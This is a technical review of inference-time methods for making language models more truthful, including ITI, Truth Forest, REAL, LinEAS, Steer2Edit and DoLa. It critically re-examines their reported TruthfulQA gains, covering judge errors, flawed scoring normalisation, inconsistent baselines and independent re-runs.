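Gains are easier to compare than raw scores, though a judge's errors can still shrink them. Suppose a judge accepts a share s of the true answers and wrongly accepts a share f of the false ones. If t is the real truth rate, then

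measured truth rate = f + (s − f) × t

and the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by (s − f). A judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.10 would report a real gain of 20 points as 17. A less accurate one with s = 0.85 and f = 0.20 would report it as 13. Replacing the judge can thus shrink a gain moderately even when the answers stay the same. The formula assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on steered and unsteered answers.

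### What the re-runs found

In August 2024, Justin Ji re-ran ITI on a range of LLaMA models, including LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, for the original project. The paper's code repository, likenneth's *honest_llama*, hosts the results and links to downloadable edited models. This re-run can show that the code works on newer models, but it is not an independent check because the repository belongs to the original team.

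Ji's downloadable models also differ slightly from ITI as Li and colleagues tested it. ITI adds the same vector at every step, so a developer can store the shift as a constant in each attention layer. The card for jujipotle's *honest_llama_7B* lists the usual settings, 48 heads and α = 15, but a stored constant acts on the user's prompt as well as the answer, while the original method edits only the tokens after the prompt. A different score from a downloaded model therefore does not necessarily contradict the paper.

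Nguyen and colleagues did the outside re-run because they needed ITI as a baseline for their own method. They used the settings from the original paper and repository, and scored the answers with judges fine-tuned from GPT-3.5. Jiang and colleagues, who include several of the same people, report identical figures, so the two papers count as one test. The table compares the True*Info gains from the re-run, in percentage points, with those in the original 2023 paper.

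| Model | Gain in 2023 | Unsteered, 2025 | With ITI, 2025 | Gain in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 11.8 | 21.2% | 26.5% | 5.4 |
| Alpaca | 32.6 | 30.4% | 37.7% | 7.3 |
| Vicuna | 22.5 | 38.2% | 49.3% | 11.0 |

All three gains are probably real, because the corresponding rises in the truth rate are between 2.7 and 4.5 times the standard error expected for 817 questions. ITI also gained 5.2 points on the 13B chat version of Llama 2 and 3.0 on Llama 3 8B. But about half of the original gain disappeared on LLaMA-7B and Vicuna, and more than three-quarters disappeared on Alpaca.

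Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences from the 2023 results to the loss of the GPT-3 judge. That may explain why unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 9 points lower than before, but it doesn't explain Alpaca's results well. The old and new judges gave unsteered Alpaca nearly the same truth rate, 32.7% and 30.9%. Under the formula above, a 34-point rise in the truth rate would shrink to 7 points only if (s − f) fell to about a fifth of its former value, which would make the new judge almost useless. The alternative is that the style of the steered answers affected the scores from one of the judges.

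Measurements that involve no judge suggest that the intervention itself was weaker. Jiang and colleagues measured how far ITI changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the same kind of divergence as Li and colleagues' 2023 paper. They found a divergence of 0.14 for Alpaca (0.61 in the 2023 paper), 0.26 for Vicuna (1.41) and 0.07 for LLaMA-7B (0.27). A lower α could account for part of the difference on LLaMA-7B, since the 2023 figure comes from a run at α = 20. For small interventions, divergence grows roughly with the square of α, so lowering α to 15 would reduce 0.27 to about 0.15, which is still twice what Jiang and colleagues measured.

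ITI's gains in multiple-choice accuracy, which also needs no judge, were likewise smaller in 2025 than in 2023. Alpaca's MC1 rose by 2.3 points in 2025, compared with 4.1 in 2023, and Vicuna's rose by 1.6 points, compared with 5.6.

It is unclear why the same published settings had a weaker effect. The model files may have differed, at least for Alpaca. Its unsteered cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 2.56 in 2023 and 2.81 in 2025. LLaMA-7B's was nearly the same in both years, at 2.16 and 2.13. A different prompt format or a change in the code could also be responsible.

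The re-run also has weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues had an incentive to accept a low score for ITI, and they tuned their own method on validation questions while leaving ITI at its published settings. Earlier audits identified the same weak-baseline problem, and here ITI is the baseline. Their table also contains at least one copying error. For few-shot prompting combined with ITI, it lists the same True*Info, truth rate and MC1 to two decimal places for LLaMA-7B and Llama 3 8B, which is hardly possible for two different models.

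The re-run therefore does not refute the 65.1%, which may have been correct with the original Alpaca copy, code and judge, but it does show that someone who follows the published instructions should not expect a gain of that size. Five to eleven points on the older LLaMA models is a better estimate, though it could be too low if ITI needs a higher α on each new model. It is still unclear whether such a gain reflects better use of the model's knowledge or just more cautious answers, because both the 2023 tests and the re-run relied mainly on TruthfulQA.

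Few-shot prompting also remains a strong alternative to ITI. In the 2025 re-run, putting 50 example answers in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's True*Info to 36.1%, almost 10 points above ITI. On the Llama 2 chat model, ITI scored 57.0%, few-shot prompting 56.0%, and the two combined 56.8%. ITI still has the practical advantage of needing no extra text in the prompt and adding almost no computation per answer.

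## Methods reported to beat Inference-Time Intervention

Many later papers report methods that score higher than ITI on TruthfulQA. Most of these methods beat the unsteered model, but often by less than the headline figures. Scores for the same unsteered model also differ between papers, sometimes by more than the improvement reported for a new method.

### How the successors work

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) find a truthfulness direction without TruthfulQA's answer labels. They show the model answers alongside a prompt about truthfulness, record the activations, and take the direction along which the differences between pairs of activations vary most. On multiple-choice questions, they pick the answer whose activation lies furthest along that direction. For steering, their stronger method runs each input with two opposed prompts and adds the difference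 in activations, so the steering vector depends on the input.

ITI learns from activations at the end of complete answers, but it must steer the model before the answer is finished. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead cuts each training answer at a random point, a technique called Random Peek. It also trains several probes for each attention head, keeps their directions at right angles to one another, and steers along a weighted sum of those directions.

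*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps ITI's mean-difference vectors but chooses the attention heads differently. For each head, it trains a small network that compresses the head's output into a few discrete codes, then ranks the heads by how well these codes separate true answers from false ones. It steers higher-ranked heads more strongly.

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes LinEAS, which rescales each activation as well as shifting it. LinEAS learns the changes for all layers together, so that activations on false answers have the same distribution as activations on true ones. Learning the layers together answers the objection that ITI computes the directions for later layers without applying the shifts to earlier ones.

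*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses steering vectors to decide which attention heads and neurons to change, then edits the weights permanently. The method is therefore not inference-time alignment, but the paper compares it with several inference-time methods.

### The reported scores

The table gives each team's own measurements in per cent. A dash means that the team published no ITI score for that model.

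| Method | Model | Score | Unsteered | ITI | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Engineering | Llama 2 7B Chat | MC1, read from activations | 31.0 | – | 58.9 |
| Truth Forest | LLaMA-7B | True*Info | 29.6 | 42.1 | 63.2 |
| Truth Forest | LLaMA-7B | MC1 | 25.6 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Truth Forest | Llama 2 7B | True*Info | 37.5 | – | 56.0 |
| REAL | LLaMA-7B | MC1 | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
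| REAL | Llama 2 7B Chat | MC1 | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| REAL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MC1 | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| REAL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MC1 | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |
| LinEAS | Qwen-7B | MC1 | 37.8 | – | 40.1 |
| LinEAS | Gemma 2 2B | MC1 | 21.2 | – | 24.2 |
| Steer2Edit | Llama 3 8B Instruct | One true answer against one false | 40.3 | – | 53.1 |

LinEAS has the smallest gains, 2 to 3 points of MC1 on three models, but Rodríguez and colleagues documented them well. They averaged results over five random seeds, and LinEAS lowered MMLU scores by at most one point. They also report gains of almost 5 points on MC1 and 7 on MC2 for Lin-AcT, an earlier method that does not optimize its changes to all layers jointly. Lin-AcT needed 1,024 training examples to achieve those gains. With only 32, it cut Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

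Rodríguez and colleagues used ITI to reduce toxic text but did not test it on TruthfulQA. For the direction, they used the classifier's weights, which Li and colleagues had found to be worse for truthfulness than the mean difference.

### How much the baselines vary

Scores from different papers, including those on ITI's own results, show how risky it is to borrow a baseline:

| Model | Score | Unsteered scores | ITI scores |
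|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | 23.6, 25.5, 25.6, 25.7 | 27.4, 29.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | True*Info | 21.2, 29.6, 30.5 | 26.5, 42.1, 42.3 |
| Alpaca | True*Info | 30.4, 32.5, 40.7 | 37.7, 65.1 |
| Vicuna | True*Info | 38.2, 51.5, 55.4 | 49.3, 74.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MC1 | 28.5, 31.0, 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | True*Info | 1.8, 58.6 | 3.4 |

The MC1 scores reported for unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat span 5.2 points across papers, which is more than REAL's 4.2-point lead over ITI. The unsteered model in the Truth Forest paper scores higher than the ITI-steered model in the REAL paper. Part of the spread is probably sampling error, because Zhan and colleagues tested on 409 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of about 2.3 points. Differences in the prompts and the choice of test questions may explain the rest.

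The two True*Info scores for Llama 2 7B Chat, 58.6% and 1.8%, are not comparable. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge model, which rated only 5% of the unsteered answers informative. Chen and colleagues used GPT-judge, and their figures imply a rate of 93%.

Chen and colleagues ran ITI on LLaMA-7B themselves and measured a True*Info gain of 12.5 points, slightly more than the 11.8 that Li and colleagues had reported. The change in the model's next-token probabilities was also nearly the same, with a divergence of 0.28 against 0.27. Because a rival team reproduced the LLaMA-7B result with the original type of judge, the much smaller gain in the 2025 re-run probably reflects a change in the judge, code or model files. Chen and colleagues did not run ITI on Alpaca, and the 65.1% reported for that model remains unconfirmed.

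### REAL's advantage over ITI

Zhan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 20% over ITI and a maximum of 81.5%. The 20% average seems to include six small improvements over LoFiT, a method that learns its vectors by training on preferred answers. The 14 improvements over ITI itself average 27%.

The larger problem is the ITI baseline, since ITI lowered MC1 below the unsteered score on four of the seven models. The 81.5% comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where REAL scored 20 points above ITI but only 4 above the unsteered model. Across all seven models, REAL beat the unsteered model by 3.3 to 12.4 points, with an average of 6.7. This is a useful improvement, and on models where ITI does harm, the gain over no steering is a better measure of what REAL adds.

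Zhan and colleagues suggest that ITI fails on the newer models because of grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share part of their computation. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because each head still has its own output for ITI to shift, and the 2025 re-run found a small gain from ITI on Llama 3 8B, which uses the same design. A badly chosen intervention strength (α) is at least as plausible an explanation. ITI leaves the model unchanged at α = 0, so tuning α on validation questions should have prevented a 16-point loss.

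However, better tuning would not necessarily close the gap. In a sweep of seven steering strengths on Llama 2 7B Chat, ITI peaked at 35.2% and REAL at 42.8%, both above their scores in the main comparison. REAL also depends on enough training data. With half the training questions, its gain over unsteered Qwen2.5-7B fell from 6.1 points to 0.7.

LoFiT did far better than either method on multiple choice, scoring 59.6% on Llama 2 7B Chat against 37.0% for REAL with ITI's vectors. But when the model wrote its own answers, LoFiT scored lower than REAL on True*Info, at 12.7% against 21.4%.

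### Truth Forest and "I have no comment"

The best-known Truth Forest result is a rise in truth rate from 40.8% to 74.5% on Llama 2 7B. But informativeness, calculated by dividing True*Info by the truth rate, fell from 92% to 75%. If every uninformative answer counts as true, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 17 points, from about 33% to 50%, and the other half of the 34-point gain in truth rate came from uninformative answers.

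Chen and colleagues published many of the answers from Llama 2 7B Chat before and after steering. In the first three categories, they list 20 questions that steering corrected, and for 15 of them the new answer is "I have no comment". The prompt included an instruction to reply this way unless completely certain. Most of these questions contain misleading clues about a person or thing that point to a famous wrong answer, such as Donald Trump, so abstaining was an improvement. But the abstentions are not evidence that steering brought out knowledge the model already had. They are probably less common in other categories.

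GPT-judge also scored at least one pair of answers oddly. The question was which country is ruled by a queen with an interest in archaeology. The unsteered model's answer, the United Kingdom, was marked wrong, but the steered model's answer, that Queen Elizabeth II is the monarch of the United Kingdom, counted as a correction.

The method's central idea, using several directions at right angles to each other, contributed little to the gain. On LLaMA-7B, Random Peek alone raised True*Info from 29.6% to 49.7%, and adding the extra directions raised it only to 50.2%. The best score, 63.2%, came from combining Random Peek with ITI's ordinary mean difference. The paper's most useful finding may therefore be that changing where ITI reads its training activations improves the score, which is also simple to re-test.

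When Chen and colleagues used only 5% of TruthfulQA for training and validation, few-shot prompting scored 45.9%, Truth Forest 41.5% and ITI 40.2%. Prompting and Truth Forest together scored 57.5%. All the truth and multiple-choice rates they measured in this setting are whole multiples of 1/120, which suggests that the test had about 120 questions and that these scores have a standard error of more than 4 points.

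The gains also barely carried over to other questions. On Natural Questions, Truth Forest raised accuracy from 43.9% to 44.3%, while Li and colleagues had reported a rise of almost 5 points with ITI.

### Is it fair to train on TruthfulQA?

Zou and colleagues left ITI out of their comparison. They explained that ITI trains and validates on TruthfulQA questions, which violates the benchmark's zero-shot rule, whereas their own method is completely unsupervised.

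In one version of Zou's method, the group used 50 examples from ARC, a set of school science questions, to find the direction, and another 25 labelled ARC examples to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction meant "true". The method therefore needs some labels, and "completely unsupervised" goes too far, but Zou is right about the main difference from Inference-Time Intervention, which is that none of those labels came from TruthfulQA's test questions. Directions from three different sources gave similar scores on Llama 2 7B Chat, between 55.0% and 58.9%, which is good evidence that the results did not come only from the quirks of one dataset.

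Cross-validation does not fully answer Zou's objection, because ITI still learns what true answers look like on this benchmark. The weak transfer to Natural Questions suggests that this matters a great deal for Truth Forest. REAL and LinEAS also train on TruthfulQA, as does *IDEEA* (2026), a later method that fits its directions on half the questions and tests on the other half. Comparing these methods with one another or with ITI is fair, but comparing them with a zero-shot method favours them.

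A second reason not to compare the 58.9% with ITI's scores is that Zou and colleagues obtained it by using the model's activations to choose an answer, without changing the model's own output. The closer comparison is with ITI's probes, which also only classify answers.

The standard MC1 procedure is also a weak baseline because it measures which answer the model is most likely to produce, and a model can assign a common myth high probability without rating it as true. Zou and colleagues tested this by asking the model to rate how truthful each answer was. On the 13B chat model, this raised the score from 35.9% to 50.3%, while the best result from reading the activations was 54.2%, so most of the gain came from asking a different question. On the 7B model, asking barely helped, and almost all of the gain came from reading the activations.

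### Higher scores from damaged models

A method trained on TruthfulQA can also learn shortcuts in the benchmark's answers. The newer two-answer version removes cues that depend on comparing several options, but not cues in the wording of a single answer. A direction learned from ARC is less exposed to this problem because it was not fitted to TruthfulQA's wording.

The experiments in *Steer2Edit* point to another weakness of two-answer scoring. Sun and colleagues tried a version of their method that spreads its edits across all the components of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The edited model scored 0% on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, but it still picked the true answer on 58.0% of TruthfulQA questions. The successful version, which edits only a few components, did so on 53.1%.

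The likely reason is that TruthfulQA's false answers are popular misconceptions, so the unedited model prefers the true answer only 40.3% of the time, while choosing at random would score 50%. An intervention that merely destroys the model's preferences can therefore gain about 10 points, and an accidental preference, perhaps for answers of a certain length, could add a few more.

Damage to the model probably does not explain the successful version's gain. Its average accuracy on the three other tasks fell only from 65.8% to 62.7%, and its score on the expert part of FACTOR rose from 41.5% to 54.2%. When Sun and colleagues used a different judge to label the training answers, TruthfulQA accuracy was 50.6% and average accuracy on the other tasks was 66.3%, slightly above the original model's 65.8%.

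The steering methods that Sun and colleagues used as baselines fared worse. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, task accuracy fell quickly as truthfulness rose for all three methods plotted: CAA, the fixed-vector version of Representation Engineering, and the newer ODESteer. Some of the apparent gain in truthfulness at high steering strengths may therefore be the same movement towards random choice.

These plots come from Sun and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method and tuned it more thoroughly than CAA and ODESteer. They tried 125 combinations of settings for their own method in a first round of search, then refined the search. They ran CAA and ODESteer at a single layer, a third of the way through the model. Steering at a different layer might have reduced accuracy less.

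The Steer2Edit paper left ITI out of its truthfulness plots but included it in a test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Of the 16 ITI settings tested, the one with the most refusals raised Llama 2 7B Chat's refusal rate from 49.9% to 81.8% but reduced task accuracy from 35.5% to 9.0%. A milder setting gave a refusal rate of 70.5% and task accuracy of 27.2%. Steer2Edit reached a refusal rate of 88.2% at nearly the same task accuracy, 28.0%.

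## Decoding by contrasting layers, re-scored on ten models

Decoding by contrasting layers (DoLa) does not learn from labelled answers, so the objection that ITI trains on its own benchmark largely doesn't apply to it. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reported that the method raised LLaMA models' TruthfulQA scores by 12 to 17 points in open-ended generation and by up to 23 points on multiple choice. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-tested the multiple-choice results on ten models. Correcting the scoring halved the 23-point gain on LLaMA-7B. Of the other nine models, only Pythia 6.9B improved noticeably.

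### How DoLa works

DoLa computes next-token probabilities from earlier layers as well as the last one, a technique known as the logit lens. In Chuang and colleagues' example about the capital of Washington State, the right answer, Olympia, becomes more probable in the later layers, while the wrong answer, Seattle, is about equally probable at every layer, so DoLa favours Olympia.

For each new token, DoLa compares the last layer, N, with a set of earlier candidate layers and picks the layer M whose prediction differs most from the last one:

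M = the candidate layer j with the largest JSD(q_N, q_j)

Here q_j(x) is the probability of token x at layer j, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. DoLa then scores each token:

F(x) = log [q_N(x) / q_M(x)] if q_N(x) ≥ c × (the highest probability in q_N)

F(x) = −∞ otherwise

Finally, it converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, an operation called softmax:

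p(x) = exp F(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp F over all tokens

The cut-off c, usually 0.1, removes tokens that have a low probability in the last layer. Suppose the last layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50, "Olympia" 0.40 and "banana" 0.001, and the early layer gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.00001. The ratios of last-layer to early-layer probability are 1, 8 and 100, so "banana" would rank first without a cut-off. With c = 0.1, DoLa excludes every token whose last-layer probability is below 0.05, a tenth of the highest, and "Olympia" gets a probability of 8/9.

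DoLa reads a model's activations but changes only the output scores, so the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) classes it as a decoding method. It counts as inference-time alignment because it doesn't change the model's weights. DoLa made decoding only 1–8% slower.

### The 2023 results

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA. The table gives their open-ended TruthfulQA results in per cent, without and with DoLa.

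| Model | Truth rate | "I have no comment" | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

The last column seems to be the share of answers that are both true and informative, because the numbers don't match the product of the two rates. That makes it a better measure than ITI's True\*Info, but it can still rise when the truth rate falls. This happened on LLaMA-33B, which had the largest gain. The model abstained far less often, and its false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. When asked about the effects of red shoes, it replied "I have no comment" without DoLa, but with DoLa it claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide. On the two smaller models, which rarely abstained, most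 of the gain came from more true answers.

The multiple-choice results were uneven. LLaMA-7B's MC1 rose from 25.6% to 32.2% and its MC2 from 40.6% to 63.8%. On the three larger models, MC2 rose by 13 to 22 points, but MC1 changed by only −1.2 to +0.6 points. Outside the LLaMA family, DoLa raised MPT-7B's share of true and informative answers from 26.6% to 46.0%. On GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, it lowered accuracy on the news part of FACTOR from 41.0% to 22.2%.

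### The missing normalisation

To score a reference answer, researchers usually add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. With DoLa, the log-probability of a token is

log p(x) = F(x) − log Z

For multiple-choice TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues skipped the softmax and summed F over each answer's tokens. This adds log Z to every token's score, so an answer can score higher just by being longer. Without a cut-off, log Z is never negative, because at least one token must be at least as probable in the last layer as in the early one.

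Suppose log Z is 2 at every token, and a question has one short false answer and one long true answer:

| | Short false answer | Long true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 2 | 5 |
| F for each token | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total without normalisation | 3 | 5 |
| Log-probability of each token | −0.5 | −1 |
| Total with normalisation | −1 | −5 |

The false answer scores better on every token, but the true answer has the better unnormalised total. MC2 for this question is 88% without normalisation and 2% with it.

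The error matters most when the early layer has no useful prediction. If it gives all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, then F(x) = log q_N(x) + log V. Normalising cancels the constant, so DoLa returns the last layer's probabilities unchanged. Without normalisation, each token's score is higher by log V, which is about 10.4 for LLaMA's 32,000-token vocabulary.

Da Silva and colleagues tested the length bias directly. They left DoLa out, took the raw scores from LLaMA-7B's last layer, shifted them so that all were positive, added 20 to each and summed them without normalising. This crude bonus reproduced nearly the whole of DoLa's published improvement:

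| LLaMA-7B, in per cent | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.7 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa without normalisation | 31.6 | 61.8 | 30.1 |
| Length bonus without DoLa | 31.8 | 61.5 | 30.0 |
| DoLa with normalisation | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |

They chose the constant 20 because it improved the scores most. The test didn't need a fair choice of settings because it only had to show that a change unrelated to facts could produce such scores. The bonus raised MC2 on all ten models, by 5 to 21 points.

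Correct scoring removes half of LLaMA-7B's MC2 gain and about a third of its MC3 gain, but the 6-point MC1 gain remains. Chuang and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that they had omitted the softmax, explaining that the scores were even better without it. Their normalised scores were 31.9% on MC1, 52.2% on MC2 and 28.2% on MC3, almost identical to those in the re-test. They gave these only for LLaMA-7B, so the large MC2 gains on the three bigger models remain uncorrected.

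Normalised scores also depend on answer length. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities, which biases the model towards short ones. A length bonus may therefore offset a real flaw in the test. But a fair comparison would give the unsteered model the same bonus, and the resulting improvement would not come from contrasting layers.

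### Results on ten models

Da Silva and colleagues tested base models from seven families on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR. For each model and benchmark, they tried four ranges of candidate layers with the cut-off at 0.1, then six cut-offs from 0 to 0.9 on the best range. The table shows percentage scores without DoLa and with DoLa at the best settings they found.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR news |
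|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
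| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

These results are biased in DoLa's favour, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the TruthfulQA settings that gave the highest MC1 on the test questions. Chuang and colleagues had chosen the layer range more carefully, by two-fold validation. The selection makes the null results on Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo more convincing, since DoLa failed to improve on the unsteered model even with the best of nine settings. It also makes Pythia's gain, about 29 of the 817 questions, less convincing. Pythia also lost 3 points on FACTOR.

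DoLa's multiple-choice scores depend heavily on the cut-off. At the usual 0.1, DoLa lowered MC1 on nine of the ten models, even with the best layer range, and raised Pythia's by only half a point. LLaMA-7B scored 25.5% at 0.1 and 31.8% at 0. Since the original normalised score was 31.9%, Chuang and colleagues probably computed their multiple-choice results without a cut-off, although their paper gives 0.1. A cut-off of 0 suits multiple choice because reference answers often contain words to which the model assigns low probability. It is a poor setting for generating text because DoLa could then choose an implausible word such as "banana".

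The best layers for LLaMA-7B also differed between the two benchmarks, so a user would have to know the type of question in advance to choose them. With the cut-off at 0.1, contrasting with the second half of the layers gave the best MC1 but lowered FACTOR accuracy from 58.5% to 53.7%. The first half raised FACTOR to 62.5% but lowered MC1 to 23.8%.

The remaining MC2 gains are weak evidence that DoLa helps. At a cut-off of 0.9, LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose to 55.6%, higher than at the chosen setting, while its MC1 fell below the unsteered score. MC2 at this cut-off was between 44% and 56% on all ten models, probably because DoLa then rules out at least one word in most answers, true or false, so they get similar scores. An MC2 near 50% can therefore come from a model that no longer favours either true or false answers, as with the damaged models in *Steer2Edit*.

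Two of the baselines look wrong. An appendix table gives unsteered Qwen 2 7B an MC1 of 35.5%, which would turn DoLa's loss on that model into a gain. But that baseline matches one of DoLa's results to four decimal places on all three metrics, so it is probably a copying error and the loss is probably real. For Llama 3 70B, the main table's baseline equals the DoLa score, but the appendix gives an unsteered MC1 of 36.8%. If the appendix is right, the apparent null result on that model may be a loss of about 1.5 points.

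The study by Da Silva and colleagues also had gaps. They chose the layer range at a cut-off of 0.1, but most models did better at 0, where a different range might have worked best. They did not test the original 12-to-17-point gains on open-ended generation, because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 judge. They also did not test DoLa on instruction-tuned models, but Sun's controlled study covers seven DoLa configurations on one such model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

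### Why contrasting layers may fail

Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens on TruthfulQA. Both probabilities stayed low through the early layers, then rose sharply at the same layer. If this pattern holds, contrasting with an early layer boosts correct and incorrect answers alike.

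*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) independently supports the late rise. It found that a logit-lens signal in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B stayed at zero for the first 70–80% of the layers and rose sharply in the last quarter. The null results are also consistent with a late rise. On Mistral and OLMo, DoLa's best MC1 was identical to the unsteered score to four decimal places, which is roughly what the formula gives when the early layer's probabilities are nearly uniform.

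But this explanation does not account for LLaMA-7B and Pythia, the two models that DoLa improved on TruthfulQA. Da Silva and colleagues describe the same simultaneous rise in both, so something else must distinguish them from the other eight. One candidate was the second stage of pretraining, on higher-quality text, that many newer models go through. In OLMo, however, the late rise had appeared by 100 billion training tokens, long before that stage. Comparing architectures revealed no clear pattern either, and Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run the controlled experiments needed to identify the cause.

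### Function vectors and task vectors

The same study tested two methods meant to replace worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and researchers add it to one layer's activation. A task vector is an activation copied from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues used up to 36 models and 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They counted how often a model given a vector and no examples reached 90% of its accuracy with five examples. Function vectors met this threshold in 20% of model–task combinations at the default settings and in 52% after a search over strengths and numbers of heads. Task vectors met it in 35%. These figures are on the high side because they use the best layer for each combination.

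### The response to the re-test

Chuang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In November 2025, Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"* still supported only first-generation LLaMA and did not correct the multiple-choice scores. Their appendix addresses part of the criticism. It gives the normalised LLaMA-7B scores and shows an open-ended gain on MPT-7B, so Da Silva and colleagues were wrong to write that the original results covered only LLaMA.

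Later papers still present DoLa as a success. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025), which adapts it to the T5 family, calls the approach effective in decoder-only models, the type both teams tested. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) describes DoLa as improving factuality and proposes a new way to choose the early layer. If correct and incorrect answers do emerge at the same layer, a better choice of early layer may not help much.

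## Fifteen truthfulness methods on instruction-tuned models

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa only on base models, but most people use instruction-tuned models. These already score much higher on TruthfulQA than LLaMA-7B or Alpaca did in 2023. In the controlled study mentioned earlier, the independent researcher Ao Sun tried 15 ways of making them more truthful, including ITI and DoLa. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the most heavily tested model, neither ITI nor DoLa showed a gain, while telling the model to reason before answering added 12 points. The prompting result is fairly convincing, at least under the judge model used, but the ITI result is much weaker because it rests on 100 questions and the intervention may have been too small.

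Eight of the 15 methods change the model or the way it picks tokens. Two are ordinary sampling settings, temperature and top-p. Three others, ITI, DoLa and contrastive decoding, come from earlier papers. Contrastive decoding subtracts a weaker model's token scores from the main model's. The last three, TRACE-LD, HiddenSteer and LoRA, add small trained components. TRACE-LD is a network of 2.3 million parameters that corrects next-token scores. The remaining seven are prompts that make the model reason about its answer or revise it.

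Four of the five models are instruction-tuned: Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 7B. The fifth is the base version of Llama 3 8B. Besides TruthfulQA, Sun used 500 questions each from TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, a test of made-up answers. But most combinations of method, model and benchmark are missing, and the results for ITI and DoLa come from one model and one benchmark.

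### The six controls

| Control | What Sun did | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Trained the add-ons on 512 HaluEval examples | The method learns answers from the test |
| Several judges | Scored answers with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-235B, and varied the judge's prompt | One judge's preferences look like truth |
| Simple baselines | Varied temperature and top-p | A complex method does no better than a free setting |
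| Length and refusals | Compared answers of limited length, and questions the plain model did not refuse | A change of style looks like a gain in truthfulness |
| Confidence intervals | Resampled the questions 10,000 times | A lucky set of questions looks like a gain |
| Repeated runs | Ran the evaluation with three random seeds | Variation between runs looks like a gain |

Temperature sets how often the model departs from its most probable token. Zero means greedy decoding, and 0.3 adds a little randomness. A top-p of 0.5 limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together hold half the probability. Neither setting adds knowledge to the model, so a truthfulness method should at least outperform them.

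The evidence for the first control is confusing. A learned adapter trained on data that included 27% of the TruthfulQA questions appeared to gain 7.5 points, but one trained on HaluEval gained only 1.0. Sun concluded that contamination can inflate gains sixfold. In a separate experiment, however, a simpler adapter gained 1.5 points with no overlap and lost 1.5 with 27% overlap. On 200 questions, 1.5 points is three questions, so this experiment shows very little. Training on test questions is still bad practice, but we can't tell from these results how much it inflates a score.

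### Scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

The table gives the truthful-and-informative score in per cent, next to the score of greedy decoding on the same questions in the same run.

| Method | Questions | Greedy | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 100 | 59.0 | 61.0 | +2.0 |
| ITI, best strength | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
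| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| TRACE-LD | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 |
| HiddenSteer | 200 | 56.5 | 52.5 | −4.0 |
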